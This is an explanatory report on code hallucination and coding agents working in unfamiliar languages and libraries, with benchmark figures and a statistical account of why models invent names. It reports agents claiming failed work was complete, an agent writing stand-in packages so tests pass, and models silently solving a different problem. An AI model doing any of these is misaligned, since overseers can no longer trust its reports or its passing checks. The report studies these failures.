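# Hallucination and autonomous software engineering outside a model's training data

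## The question and the terms it depends on

Large language models learn to write code from collections of text that include much public source code. They sometimes write code that relies on things that do not exist, such as a made-up package or library function, which researchers call hallucination. Models also do worse in languages, libraries and codebases that were scarce or missing in their training data.

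Both weaknesses matter more now that models work inside coding agents, which carry out whole programming tasks instead of suggesting a line or two. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from five leading agents in six months. A programmer who reads a suggestion before accepting it can reject an invented function, but nobody makes that check when an agent works alone. Whether hallucination therefore rules out unsupervised software engineering outside the training data depends on several separate facts about models and agents, and on some terms that the literature uses loosely.

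### How a coding agent works

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. A *coding agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's agent Codex. A program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a shell command. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a final message, and nothing in the loop itself checks whether that message is true.

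Ben Sghaier and colleagues give a small example in which Qwen Code, an open-source agent, has to fix a failing test. The agent runs the test to confirm that it fails. It then reads the relevant source files, edits the code and runs the test again, and it keeps going until everything passes.

A *step* is one pass through this loop, in which the model reasons and takes one action. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way, and the 1,794 runs it analysed averaged about 35 steps each. Other writers use different units, such as Bolin's "turn", which covers everything between a user's message and the agent's reply and can include hundreds of tool calls.

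The *harness* is the software around the model. Among other things, it controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, when validation runs and when the agent may stop (*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, 2026). The choice of harness can change results a lot. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that the model MiniMax-M3 solved an average of 21.6% of tasks in one harness and 39.6% in another. A DeepSeek model got its best average in the harness where MiniMax-M3 got its worst. Newer harnesses are not reliably better. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model on 50 bug-fixing tasks and found no significant improvement, though the later releases used nearly twice as much text. A failure rate therefore describes a model and a harness together, and a high one does not by itself reveal a gap in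 what the model knows.

An agent can draw on what the model learned in training, which stays fixed during a run, and on whatever is in the prompt, such as files it has opened, documentation and error messages. It can therefore get information about a domain missing from the training data if someone has written a manual that it can open. The prompt has a maximum length, called the context window. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version.

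### Hallucination and code error

Many wrong programs contain no hallucination. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026), which tested models on programming requests that nobody could satisfy, offers a practical way to tell hallucinations from other errors by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without replacing the things it relies on.

A quicksort (a standard sorting algorithm) with a wrong boundary between its partitions contains a *code error*. Quicksort exists, the task is solvable, and changing one bound fixes the program. Importing `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a *hallucination* because no such module exists. A debugger has nothing to repair, so the programmer must find something real to put in its place. The term also covers false claims about code, such as Dasu and colleagues' example of a program said to factor numbers in polynomial time by the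 "Jordan-Perron breakthrough", a method that does not exist.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Ordinary debugging can remove a code error, while the useful check for an invented package is to look it up in the package registry. Both methods may fail to help with a false claim in a comment.

Some cases are borderline, such as when a model picks a real function that is wrong for the purpose. Dasu and colleagues count this as an error if the function could meet some reading of the requirement, and as a hallucination if the model wrongly attributes some behaviour to the function.

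Other researchers distinguish hallucinations from ordinary errors differently. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, start from a similar definition, centred on fabricated or unsupported elements. They classify `pritn` in place of `print` as a mere mistake and a call to a nonexistent `calculateSquareRoot()` as a hallucination. Yet their list of hallucination types also includes a bubble sort where the user wanted a merge sort, even though bubble sort is a real algorithm. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, separate code errors from hallucinations but note that an earlier paper by Tian and colleagues treats code errors as one type of hallucination.

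The same line of code can be labelled a code error or a hallucination, depending on the definition. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a model calling a real function, `ndonnx.where`, with one argument instead of the required three. By the debugger test this is a code error, since supplying the missing arguments fixes the call. Miranda-Pena and colleagues count code that misrepresents a library's interface as hallucination, which would probably include this call. Hallucination rates from two papers are comparable only if both define hallucination the same way, and often they don't.

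Errors in unfamiliar languages are harder to classify. A model writing a program in a new language might, for example, use a construct that exists only in Rust. Miranda-Pena and colleagues exclude syntax errors, comparing them to grammatical slips in prose. Dasu and colleagues have a category for hallucinations that do not parse, and they count fictional language features among the things a model can invent. The debugger test does not clearly classify the error, because removing the Rust construct is an ordinary fix but also replaces something that doesn't exist in the new language.

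### Four kinds of unfamiliar domain

"Outside the training data" can describe at least four situations.

The programming language may be rare. Researchers call Racket and Julia *low-resource languages* because they have some public code, but far less than Python or Java.

The language may be new or proprietary, so a model has seen almost none of it. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, call such languages *no-resource* and note that they often arise inside companies. Some are *domain-specific languages*, which serve one kind of job, such as describing circuits or configuring servers. Outsiders cannot test models on a company's secret language, so Giagnorio and colleagues used two young public ones as stand-ins: Gleam, which reached version 1 in March 2024, and MoonBit, whose compiler came out that December.

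The programming language may be in the model's training data when the library or codebase is not. Most companies have internal code like this, with its own data structures and conventions. Zhang and colleagues also had to use stand-ins for private libraries, and chose two Python libraries first released in 2024. A public stand-in may well resemble other public code more than a real private library would.

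Or the method may be one that nobody has published, even if the language and every library are ordinary. An agent working with an odd language or a private library can read a manual or the source code, if it has access, but it has nothing to read about an unpublished method.

Papers often run "rare" and "absent" together. The repository counts that Giagnorio and colleagues collected in July 2025 show how much ground the labels cover:

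| Language | Public GitHub repositories | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | high-resource |
| Java | 18,700,000 | high-resource |
| R | 981,000 | low-resource |
| Lua | 517,000 | low-resource |
| Haskell | 155,000 | low-resource |
| Julia | 81,000 | low-resource |
| Racket | 22,200 | low-resource |
| Gleam | 2,900 | no-resource |
| MoonBit | 400 | no-resource |

R and Racket have the same label, although R has 44 times as many repositories. Even a "no-resource" language can have some code: about 560 Gleam repositories existed before March 2024, the latest known training-data cutoff among the models in the study. Giagnorio and colleagues say they cannot verify that either "no-resource" language was absent from the training data, because the models' developers have not described that data in enough detail.

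FORM, a decades-old language for symbolic algebra in physics, illustrates the confusion. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a "true zero-shot language", meaning one that models have to write without having learned it. Without documentation, no model produced a valid program on one test set, but GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of the tasks on another. The paper attributes this to the second set's tasks being self-contained and closer to generic symbolic programming. That may be right, but "rare" is probably the better word for FORM, because a model with no exposure to it could hardly have written working programs at that rate.

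The difference affects what we can conclude from a bad result. Public code in a young language accumulates. Gleam, for example, grew from 560 repositories to 2,900 in about sixteen months. A language that was nearly absent from one generation of models' training data may therefore be merely rare in the next generation's, but a company's private language stays absent unless the company itself acts to change that.

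### What "autonomous" asks for

Companies hand over control to agents gradually. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes a progression that starts with "shadow mode", where the agent proposes actions and a person decides. In the next stage, a person checks consequential actions. In the last, "bounded autonomy", the agent acts freely within fixed permissions. Most deployments in regulated industries have not reached that last stage.

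In this report, an agent works autonomously if it finishes the task correctly without a person checking each step, and if it fails rarely enough for the intended use. A person may still set the task and look at the final product.

An agent can finish an assignment without doing it correctly. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) examined agents that build on their own earlier code over a series of assignments. (The paper calls each assignment a step, though one may contain many steps in the sense above.) In 52% of the failed assignments, the agent reported that the work was complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. A supervisor can learn very little from such a report, because assignments that came with one still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% of all assignments.

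The acceptable failure rate depends on the job. Failing one time in ten is a nuisance in a throwaway script but makes a payment system unusable. Human engineers ship bugs too, so the standard is not zero failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. The difference matters because an employer can keep the predictable agent away from the tasks it gets wrong. The paper therefore measures consistency, robustness to small changes in conditions, how well an agent's confidence matches its results, and how severe its failures are.

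### The claim as four links

With the terms in place, the claim that hallucination blocks autonomous software engineering outside the training data comes apart into four statements:

1. Models invent more where training data is thin. Gao and colleagues say this of private codebases and proprietary interfaces, where a model has had little exposure.
2. Inventions compound over many steps. *From Determinism to Delegation* makes the general point that small chances of error multiply over a long task, and Zhao and colleagues warn that one wrong decision can spread silently through many later actions.
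3. Nothing catches the inventions in time. Dasu and colleagues observe that hallucinated code often compiles and runs.
4. Better models will not fix this soon. Dasu and colleagues expect that invented package names will outlast the next model generation unless someone adds an outside check, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* finds that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy.

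The claim depends on all four conditions. If models hallucinated no more in an unfamiliar language than in Python, hallucination would be no special obstacle there. If each hallucination broke only the line that contained it, long tasks would not make the problem worse. If a compiler or a test exposed hallucinations early enough, the agent could replace them and continue with some delay. And if the next models hallucinated far less, the claim would describe only a temporary limitation.

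Agents can also fail in unfamiliar domains without inventing anything. They make coding errors, misread requests or stop too early, and sometimes the harness crashes. Any of these could explain a low success rate in Racket or on a private codebase, so the low rate is not by itself evidence that hallucination is to blame. If one of the four links does not hold, hallucination is not to blame, but that would not show that agents are ready to work alone.

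## Why models invent code, and how often

A language model writes code one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. It computes how likely every possible next token is, given the text so far, and picks one of the more likely ones. This process doesn't include checking names against a list of existing packages. If a library's name occurred many times in the training data, its tokens are usually the most likely continuation, so the model reproduces the name correctly. When the name was rare or missing, the model may instead write a different string that looks like a library name, because that string is more likely.

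Because only finitely many packages exist, a model can also begin a package name in a way that matches no real package. However it then finishes the name, the result is an invented package. Joseph Spracklen, who led an early study of invented packages, explained this problem in Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*.

Invented names therefore tend to look like real ones. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, collected the nonexistent crates (Rust's word for packages) that models referred to. After excluding names from Rust's standard library, they found that 86% of the remaining cases were within five character edits of a real crate, and a third only lacked a hyphen, like `httpresponse` for `http-response`. Of the names that came up more than ten times, 39% belonged to another language or platform, such as `winuser`, from Windows programming.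 Go packages often have web addresses as names, and *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that one small model invented more than half of the github.com addresses it gave for them.

Module names that models use often seem to be real. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined code from real conversations with ChatGPT, mostly with the older model GPT-3.5. Every module name that appeared in hundreds of snippets was real, and 74% of the invented Python names appeared only once. Names that are common in a model's output are probably also common in its training data, though the two frequencies are not the same.

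### The statistical argument

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) expressed this intuition mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, so a model that would do badly at telling them apart must also produce some invalid ones.

A set of plausible statements consists of valid statements, *V*, and errors, *E*. We generously assume that the training text contains no errors. A *base model* has been through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate a large body of text. It gives each statement a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in *E*.

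Now use the same model as a classifier. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, and the other half are random draws from *E*. Label a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Write err_iiv for the share of wrong labels ("iiv" stands for "Is It Valid"). Kalai and colleagues proved that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

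The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training distribution those statements make up. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could fit its training text better just by rescaling those probabilities.

A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a library has 100 functions, all equally common in the training text, and each has one real name and 99 plausible wrong ones. That makes 100 true statements of the form "the function that does this has that name", and 9,900 false ones. Suppose also that δ is zero, and that the model puts 16% of the true statements below the threshold and 4% of the false ones above it. Its error rate as a classifier is the average of these two rates, 10%.

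The 396 false statements above the threshold each have a probability of more than 1/9,900, so together they make up more than 4% of the model's output. The statements below the threshold make up 16% of the training text, so a calibrated model gives them a total probability of 16%. True statements can account for at most 100/9,900 of this, or about 1 percentage point, because each is below the threshold. That leaves at least 15% for false statements. The error rate is therefore at least 4% + 15% = 19%, which matches the formula's result of twice 10%, minus 1%.

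A classifier does badly when there is no pattern to learn. Birthdays are the standard example, since they can't be inferred from a person's name. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate to the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next observation will be new as the share of past observations that had occurred only once. If many facts appear only once in the training data, many more probably never appear, and the model can only guess at those. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

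"About" covers some correction terms. With probability at least 99%, the guaranteed minimum is

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples and the second term uses the question with the fewest wrong answers. With 364 wrong dates per person, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the minimum comes to 18% for a hundred million examples and 8% for one million. For a hundred thousand it is below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The true error rate can of course be much higher than the minimum.

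The theorem gives a theoretical reason to expect the first link in the claim, that models invent more where training data is thin, because a rarely used library has more functions that the training text mentions once or never. But names in code are less arbitrary than birthdays. Libraries follow conventions, so a model can often guess the name of a function it has never seen, though the same conventions lead it to a convincing wrong name when the library departs from them. The theorem therefore suggests that hallucination is more frequent with rarely used libraries, but it can't be used to calculate the rate for Racket or for a company's internal library.

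*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defined a "fact" as anything that the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia. Correct code for a library released after training would also count as a hallucination, so this definition is useless for asking whether agents can work outside their training data. The 2025 argument also covers hallucination in the ordinary sense of a plausible falsehood.

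### Why models guess instead of abstaining

After pretraining, developers adjust a model in post-training, often partly to reduce hallucination. A model could learn to say "I don't know" at this stage, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting a function's name right. A guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores better, as it would at any chance above zero. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found this all-or-nothing scoring in nine, including SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark in which a patch either passes the tests or fails.

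Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model has a chance *c* of being right, its expected score for answering is then *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 50%, the penalty is one point, so the 30% guess has an expected score of −0.4 and abstaining is better.

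Kalai and colleagues infer from this arithmetic that hallucinations persist after post-training because developers optimise for such scores. The arithmetic is indisputable, but the causal claim is less certain because they did not train models under both scoring rules to see how much difference the rule makes.

### What this leaves open for agents

Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, but only base models have to be calibrated.

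An agent that can look things up can also avoid the errors the argument predicts. The theorem covers models that respond to a prompt, but the bound depends on what the prompt contains. If the agent has opened the library's manual, it can tell the real function name from the wrong ones by reading, so err_iiv and the bound can both be close to zero. The theorem also applies only to a single output. An agent that imports a nonexistent module and runs the code gets an error message and another try, and the theorem doesn't limit how good the final program can be.

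Letting a model look things up does not remove its incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that all-or-nothing scoring still favours guessing when a search finds nothing.

In a small student project, *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) studied agents that install whatever a codebase needs in order to run. One of them, SetupX, correctly restored missing components in three real codebases when the components were publicly available. When the missing package was out of reach, for example on a private server, SetupX wrote a stand-in in all 16 runs where no rule forbade it, and the tests passed. A stand-in isn't quite a hallucination, because the agent creates the thing its code relies on, but the effect is similar for the person who receives the work, because the program appears to use a package that it doesn't have. The result depends on the set-up,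 since a simpler agent with a direct rule against stand-ins and a clear way to stop and report the problem produced none in 16 runs.

### Rates on ordinary requests

Invented packages are the easiest kind of invented code to count, because public registries (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust) list the real ones. Functions have no central list, so most published rates leave out invented functions in real packages and understate how much code models invent.

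Spracklen's baseline study collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% for open models. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports the study's overall rate as 19.7%, with 205,474 different invented names. In the conversations in *WildCode Revisited*, 14.4% of distinct Python package names and 3.5% of distinct JavaScript names were invented. Counting each name once, however often it appears, raises the rate because the popular packages are the real ones.

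The most useful recent figures for closed models come from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). In April 2026, Churilov put Spracklen's questions to five newer models. About half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest. Four of the models are closed: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fifth, DeepSeek V3.2, is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it.

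Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages that these models named did not exist. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, was 4.8%, so the large gap between open and closed models had disappeared, at least in this case. Only 2.2% to 3.4% of responses contained an invented package. The rate per response matters more for the work an agent might do, because a single bad import can stop a program. But it makes GPT-5.4-mini look better than it should, because that model, which Churilov ran at its lowest reasoning setting, gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

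Several things could have raised or lowered these rates. The questions had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would lower the rates. Models invented packages more often when answering questions written by a model (about 5% of package mentions) than questions from Stack Overflow (2% to 3%), perhaps because the model-written questions are less like anything in the training data. None of the models could search the web or query a registry. Two of the five are small versions within their model families, and none was released after March 2026.

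Counting errors can also inflate these rates. A Python package and the module it provides can have different names, and Churilov's first versions counted some correct imports as inventions. Fixing this and checking names against the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found a larger source of error. Modules from Python's standard library, such as `os` and `json`, are not listed in any registry, and counting them as inventions can add up to 9.4 percentage points to a model's rate.

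All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, more than half of them one character away from a real package's name. Churilov suggests that the companies that make the models train them on the same misleading tutorials, or that the models apply the same naming conventions too broadly. Attackers can exploit these shared names by registering malicious packages under them. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malware.

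Packages should be easiest for a model in Python and JavaScript, so these rates are weak evidence about unfamiliar domains. The rate for Rust, a less popular language, looks much worse at first. Zheng and colleagues found that 22% of the crate names in models' Rust code did not exist. The rate ranged from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 27% for Claude 4 Opus, with GPT-5 in between.

However, about 45% of these "inventions" were real modules of Rust's standard library that the model had treated as separate crates. By the debugger test those are code errors, since writing out the full path fixes them. If the same share applies to the overall rate, that rate falls to about 12%. This is still more than twice Churilov's figures, though the models, tasks and counting methods differ.

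The rate also hardly changed with the size of the model. It stayed between 19% and 22% across six versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too little Rust for extra size to help, which would fit the statistical argument. But they also say that their list of real crates probably misses some alternative names, and this counting flaw could produce the same flat rate.

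### Requests that nobody can satisfy

In all of these studies, the model chose the packages. Dasu and colleagues instead tested requests that asked for something impossible, and found a much higher overall hallucination rate.

Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests by hand, in six languages, and noted why no program could satisfy each one. Some asked for something theoretically impossible, such as counting the exact number of distinct items in an unlimited stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named something plausible that did not exist, like a Rust crate called `serde_ultra`. A third, mixed group contained misspelled package names, JavaScript libraries requested in Python, classic exercises changed so that the textbook answer is wrong, and open tasks in which the model might invent something unprompted. As controls, they edited 91 of the requests slightly to make them solvable, for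 example by replacing the fictional crate with a real one.

Seventeen open-weight models each answered every request once, without tools. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers with access to the notes. Its verdicts matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. In the other 15%, they gave a sound answer without refusing, for example by silently correcting a misspelling. Hallucination rates ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. Of the 1,547 answers to the solvable controls, 95% were correct and only one was a refusal, so the models were almost never too cautious. These results are roughly what one would expect if training rewards attempts but not abstaining, although the experiment does not test that explanation.

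Larger models did better, but by very different amounts. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets.

| Model size (parameters) | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent entities | Of these, npm packages and Rust crates | Typos and other mixed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion or fewer (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% | 34% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% | 10% |
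| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% | 13% |

A likely reason is that textbooks and papers repeatedly state well-known impossibility results, while hardly any text states that a particular package does not exist. A model has to infer that from the name's absence from its training data, which is difficult because thousands of real packages also appear there only rarely.

The models in this comparison differed in more than size. Those up to 32 billion parameters ran in a compressed form, and several of them were also older. gpt-oss is a better test of size because its versions, of about 20 and 120 billion parameters, share a training recipe. Both hallucinated on 46% of requests overall. The larger one hallucinated slightly less often on theory (26% against 30%) and about as often on nonexistent entities (80% against 79%).

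MiniMax-M3 was an exception, with a rate of 31% on nonexistent entities. It also reasons at great length, and on 28 of its 361 prompts, eight of which were solvable, it reached its output limit without answering. Reasoning did not guarantee good results. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for a non-reasoning model of the same size.

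Whether models invented code depended more on how suspicious a request looked than on how impossible it was. Models accepted a misspelled package name 14% of the time, but when the name was fictional and correctly spelled, they invented a matching npm package 94% of the time. The rate was 87% for Rust crates, 63% for Python packages and 33% for Java interfaces. The choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for the choice of model.

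Wording seemed to matter too. Requests for an example "for our internal docs" led to hallucination 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests from someone who claimed to be learning the language. The 95% confidence interval for this 21-point gap runs from 8 to 34 points, and part of the gap may come from the requests themselves, because each appeared in only one wording. If the effect is real, agents may hallucinate more often, because their assignments usually read like routine work.

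In 66% of hallucinations, the model gave no caveat. When asked for the fictional npm package `dotenv-vault-lite`, for example, DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip. In another 19%, the model warned that what the user asked for might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. In 13%, it solved a different problem without saying so. These shares are rough, since the judge and the human labels agreed on the type of behaviour only 67% of the time. The three models that hallucinated least gave warnings in 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest models.

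None of these percentages estimates how often an agent would invent code in practice. DeepSeek V3.2, which was tested in both experiments, had very different hallucination rates depending on the task. It complied with all 22 of Dasu and colleagues' requests for nonexistent npm packages and Rust crates. But it hallucinated on none of the solvable controls, and in Churilov's test only 2.9% of the JavaScript packages it named were invented.

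*Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls a hallucination "induced" when the request supplies the false name and "natural" when it does not. Djire and colleagues compared the two in small open models with one to eight billion parameters. They found that planting fictional names in the prompts raised the rate of invented packages by up to 45 percentage points.

Induced hallucination could still occur in real work. An old ticket might name a package that has since disappeared, or an agent might invent a name early in a run and find it in its own prompt later. Nobody knows how common such cases are. Dasu and colleagues tested no closed models, and the models they did test had no way to check their answers. An agent told to install `dotenv-vault-lite` would find within seconds that npm has no such package, unless an attacker had registered the name.

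## Accuracy in languages with little public code

Most counts of invented packages come from Python and JavaScript, the languages most common in models' training data. To see how accuracy changes with less training data, researchers give a model the same tasks in several languages and run its programs against tests. The usual measure is *pass@1*, the share of tasks the model solves on a single attempt. Failures of every kind lower this score, not only hallucinations.

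### The same tasks in nine languages

Giagnorio and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They prepared three sets of exercises in nine languages: HumanEval and MBPP, which are widely used sets of short exercises, and McEval-Hard, a new set of 227 harder ones. For each exercise, the model receives an English description of a function and its first line, and writes the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and two open 32-billion-parameter models each attempted every exercise ten times per language, without tools or documentation.

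Their pass@1 scores on McEval-Hard were:

| Language | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Qwen 2.5 Coder | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 78% | 89% | 71% | 70% |
| Java | 59% | 86% | 73% | 65% |
| R | 55% | 80% | 48% | 40% |
| Lua | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| Haskell | 54% | 84% | 32% | 27% |
| Julia | 52% | 73% | 48% | 45% |
| Racket | 32% | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| Gleam | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| MoonBit | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

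Accuracy declines unevenly from Python to Racket. Python has almost a thousand times as many public repositories as Racket, yet GPT-4o still solved a third of the tasks in Racket. Accuracy was far lower in Gleam and MoonBit, where no model solved more than about 1% of the tasks.

Among the low-resource languages, the number of repositories is a poor predictor of accuracy. R has nearly twice as many as Lua, but the models did better in Lua in 11 of 12 comparisons (four models on three sets of tasks). Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua's similarity to Python helps the models. Accuracy also depends on the model. Qwen 3's score in Haskell was less than half its score in Java, while o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did almost as well in Haskell as in Java. In Gleam, o3-mini's reasoning gave it no advantage.

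On the two easier sets, the models scored between 5% and 20% in Gleam and MoonBit, but some of those tasks hardly test knowledge of the language. In one, the model has to compute the volume of a cube. The prompt already contains the function's first line, so the model only has to write `return l * l * l;`, which is valid in both MoonBit and Java.

Most failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors. These made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures and, in Gleam, up to 90% of o3-mini's. In the other languages, syntax errors typically accounted for less than 10% of failures, except in Java, where they accounted for around 30%. The models could therefore mostly write valid Racket and Julia, and failed in those languages for other reasons.

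### What newer models change

These scores are out of date. The training data of GPT-4o and o3-mini ends in October 2023, and that of Qwen 2.5 Coder in March 2024. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving generated code, lists cutoffs of April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and March 2026 for Gemini 4 Argon. Current models have probably been trained on much more Gleam and MoonBit code, so the 1% scores are now a better guide to how models perform in companies' private languages than in Gleam or MoonBit.

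More recently, Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Perish or Flourish?*, gave three generations of OpenAI models 721 problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming. GPT-3.5 solved 14% of them in Haskell and 22% in Java. GPT-4o solved 27% and 44%, and GPT-5 solved 42% and 61%. Lang and colleagues conclude that the gap has widened. It has in percentage points, but the Haskell score has stayed between 62% and 69% of the Java score. The GPT-5 figures understate the model's ability because it ran with its reasoning switched off.

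GPT-5's programs failed to compile 24% of the time in Haskell and 5% of the time in Java. That difference is about as large as the gap in accuracy between the two languages. An agent would see the compiler's error message and could try again, so the gap might be much smaller for an agent than it is in single-attempt scores.

Comparisons of accuracy between languages are only informative if the tasks are the same. In *AutoCodeBench* (2025), the top models did better in a "low-resource" group that included Racket and Elixir than in Python, C++, Java and C#, probably because the benchmark used a weaker model to filter out easy problems. That model failed many easy problems in the rarer languages, so they stayed in the benchmark.

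Large gaps also appear between languages with plenty of public code. In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) tested models on the same contest problems in twelve mainstream languages. gpt-oss-120b and a large Qwen3 reasoning model scored similarly in Python, at 71% and 74%, but in Rust gpt-oss-120b solved 70% and the Qwen model only 48%. Both developers had access to the same public Rust code, so the amount of it can't explain the difference between the models. Each developer's choice of training data probably matters, and a 20-point gap in a rarer language may have the same cause.

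### Training a model on a new language

Giagnorio and colleagues tried several ways to teach a model Gleam and MoonBit, starting with the simplest. With either five relevant code examples or passages retrieved from the documentation added to the prompt, no model solved more than about 2% of the hard tasks in Gleam or 12% in MoonBit. They also compiled a manual for each language, covering everything the test tasks required. With these manuals, Qwen 2.5 Coder solved 1.8% in Gleam and 6.6% in MoonBit.

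Training the model further worked better. Giagnorio and colleagues collected 28 million tokens of public code and documentation for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit, and continued pretraining Qwen 2.5 Coder on each. This raised its accuracy to 12% in Gleam and 26% in MoonBit.

The difficulty is that this kind of training suits a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions. Applying it to a model that has learned to follow them can damage that ability, and teaching the skill again is expensive. Giagnorio and colleagues instead copied it over by arithmetic on the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

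new model = base model trained on Gleam + (instruction-following model − base model)

The change that instruction training made to the original base model can be added to the Gleam version with almost no computation, but all the models must share one architecture. This approach solved 26% of the hard tasks in Gleam and 33% in MoonBit. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, treated the same way, solved 22% and 20%, more than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 did with any other remedy tested on it.

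The 33% score in MoonBit matches the ordinary Qwen 2.5 Coder's score in Racket. A modest amount of code can therefore take a model from nearly useless in a language to about as good as it is in a rare one like Racket, though still far below Qwen 2.5 Coder's 71% in Python. *Agnostics* (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct programs. This raised small Qwen models from near zero to about 7% in OCaml and 15% in Fortran, on different tasks.

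### Drifting into a better-known language

Cangjie is Huawei's language for writing apps on its HarmonyOS operating system. According to *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026), it was first released in June 2024, and even advanced models have had little exposure to it. For *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (2026), Cheng, Liu and colleagues translated 248 Python tasks into Cangjie by hand, 164 of them single functions and 84 whole classes (groups of related functions that share data). They tested six large models on the tasks. GPT-5 solved 4.8% without help, and Kimi-K2, the best of the six, solved 15.3%.

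In most of the failed programs, the models used constructs from Python, Rust, Java or Swift, such as `if x > 0:` where Cangjie requires brackets around the condition. The compiler rejected nearly all of these programs before any test could run.

Models can also write code in a different language from the one requested. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Language Confusion*, asked ten models, all small or now outdated, for programs in 13 languages. Depending on the model, between 74% and 98% of the programs were in the right language. The rest were usually in Python or a close relative of the target, such as Java in place of C#, and over 90% of these wrong-language programs were syntactically valid in the language the model used instead. On another set of tasks, whose prompts named the language, most models used the right one more than 99% of the time. Compressing a model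 to run on cheaper hardware made the problem worse. StarCoder2's share of programs in the right language fell from 74% to 52%.

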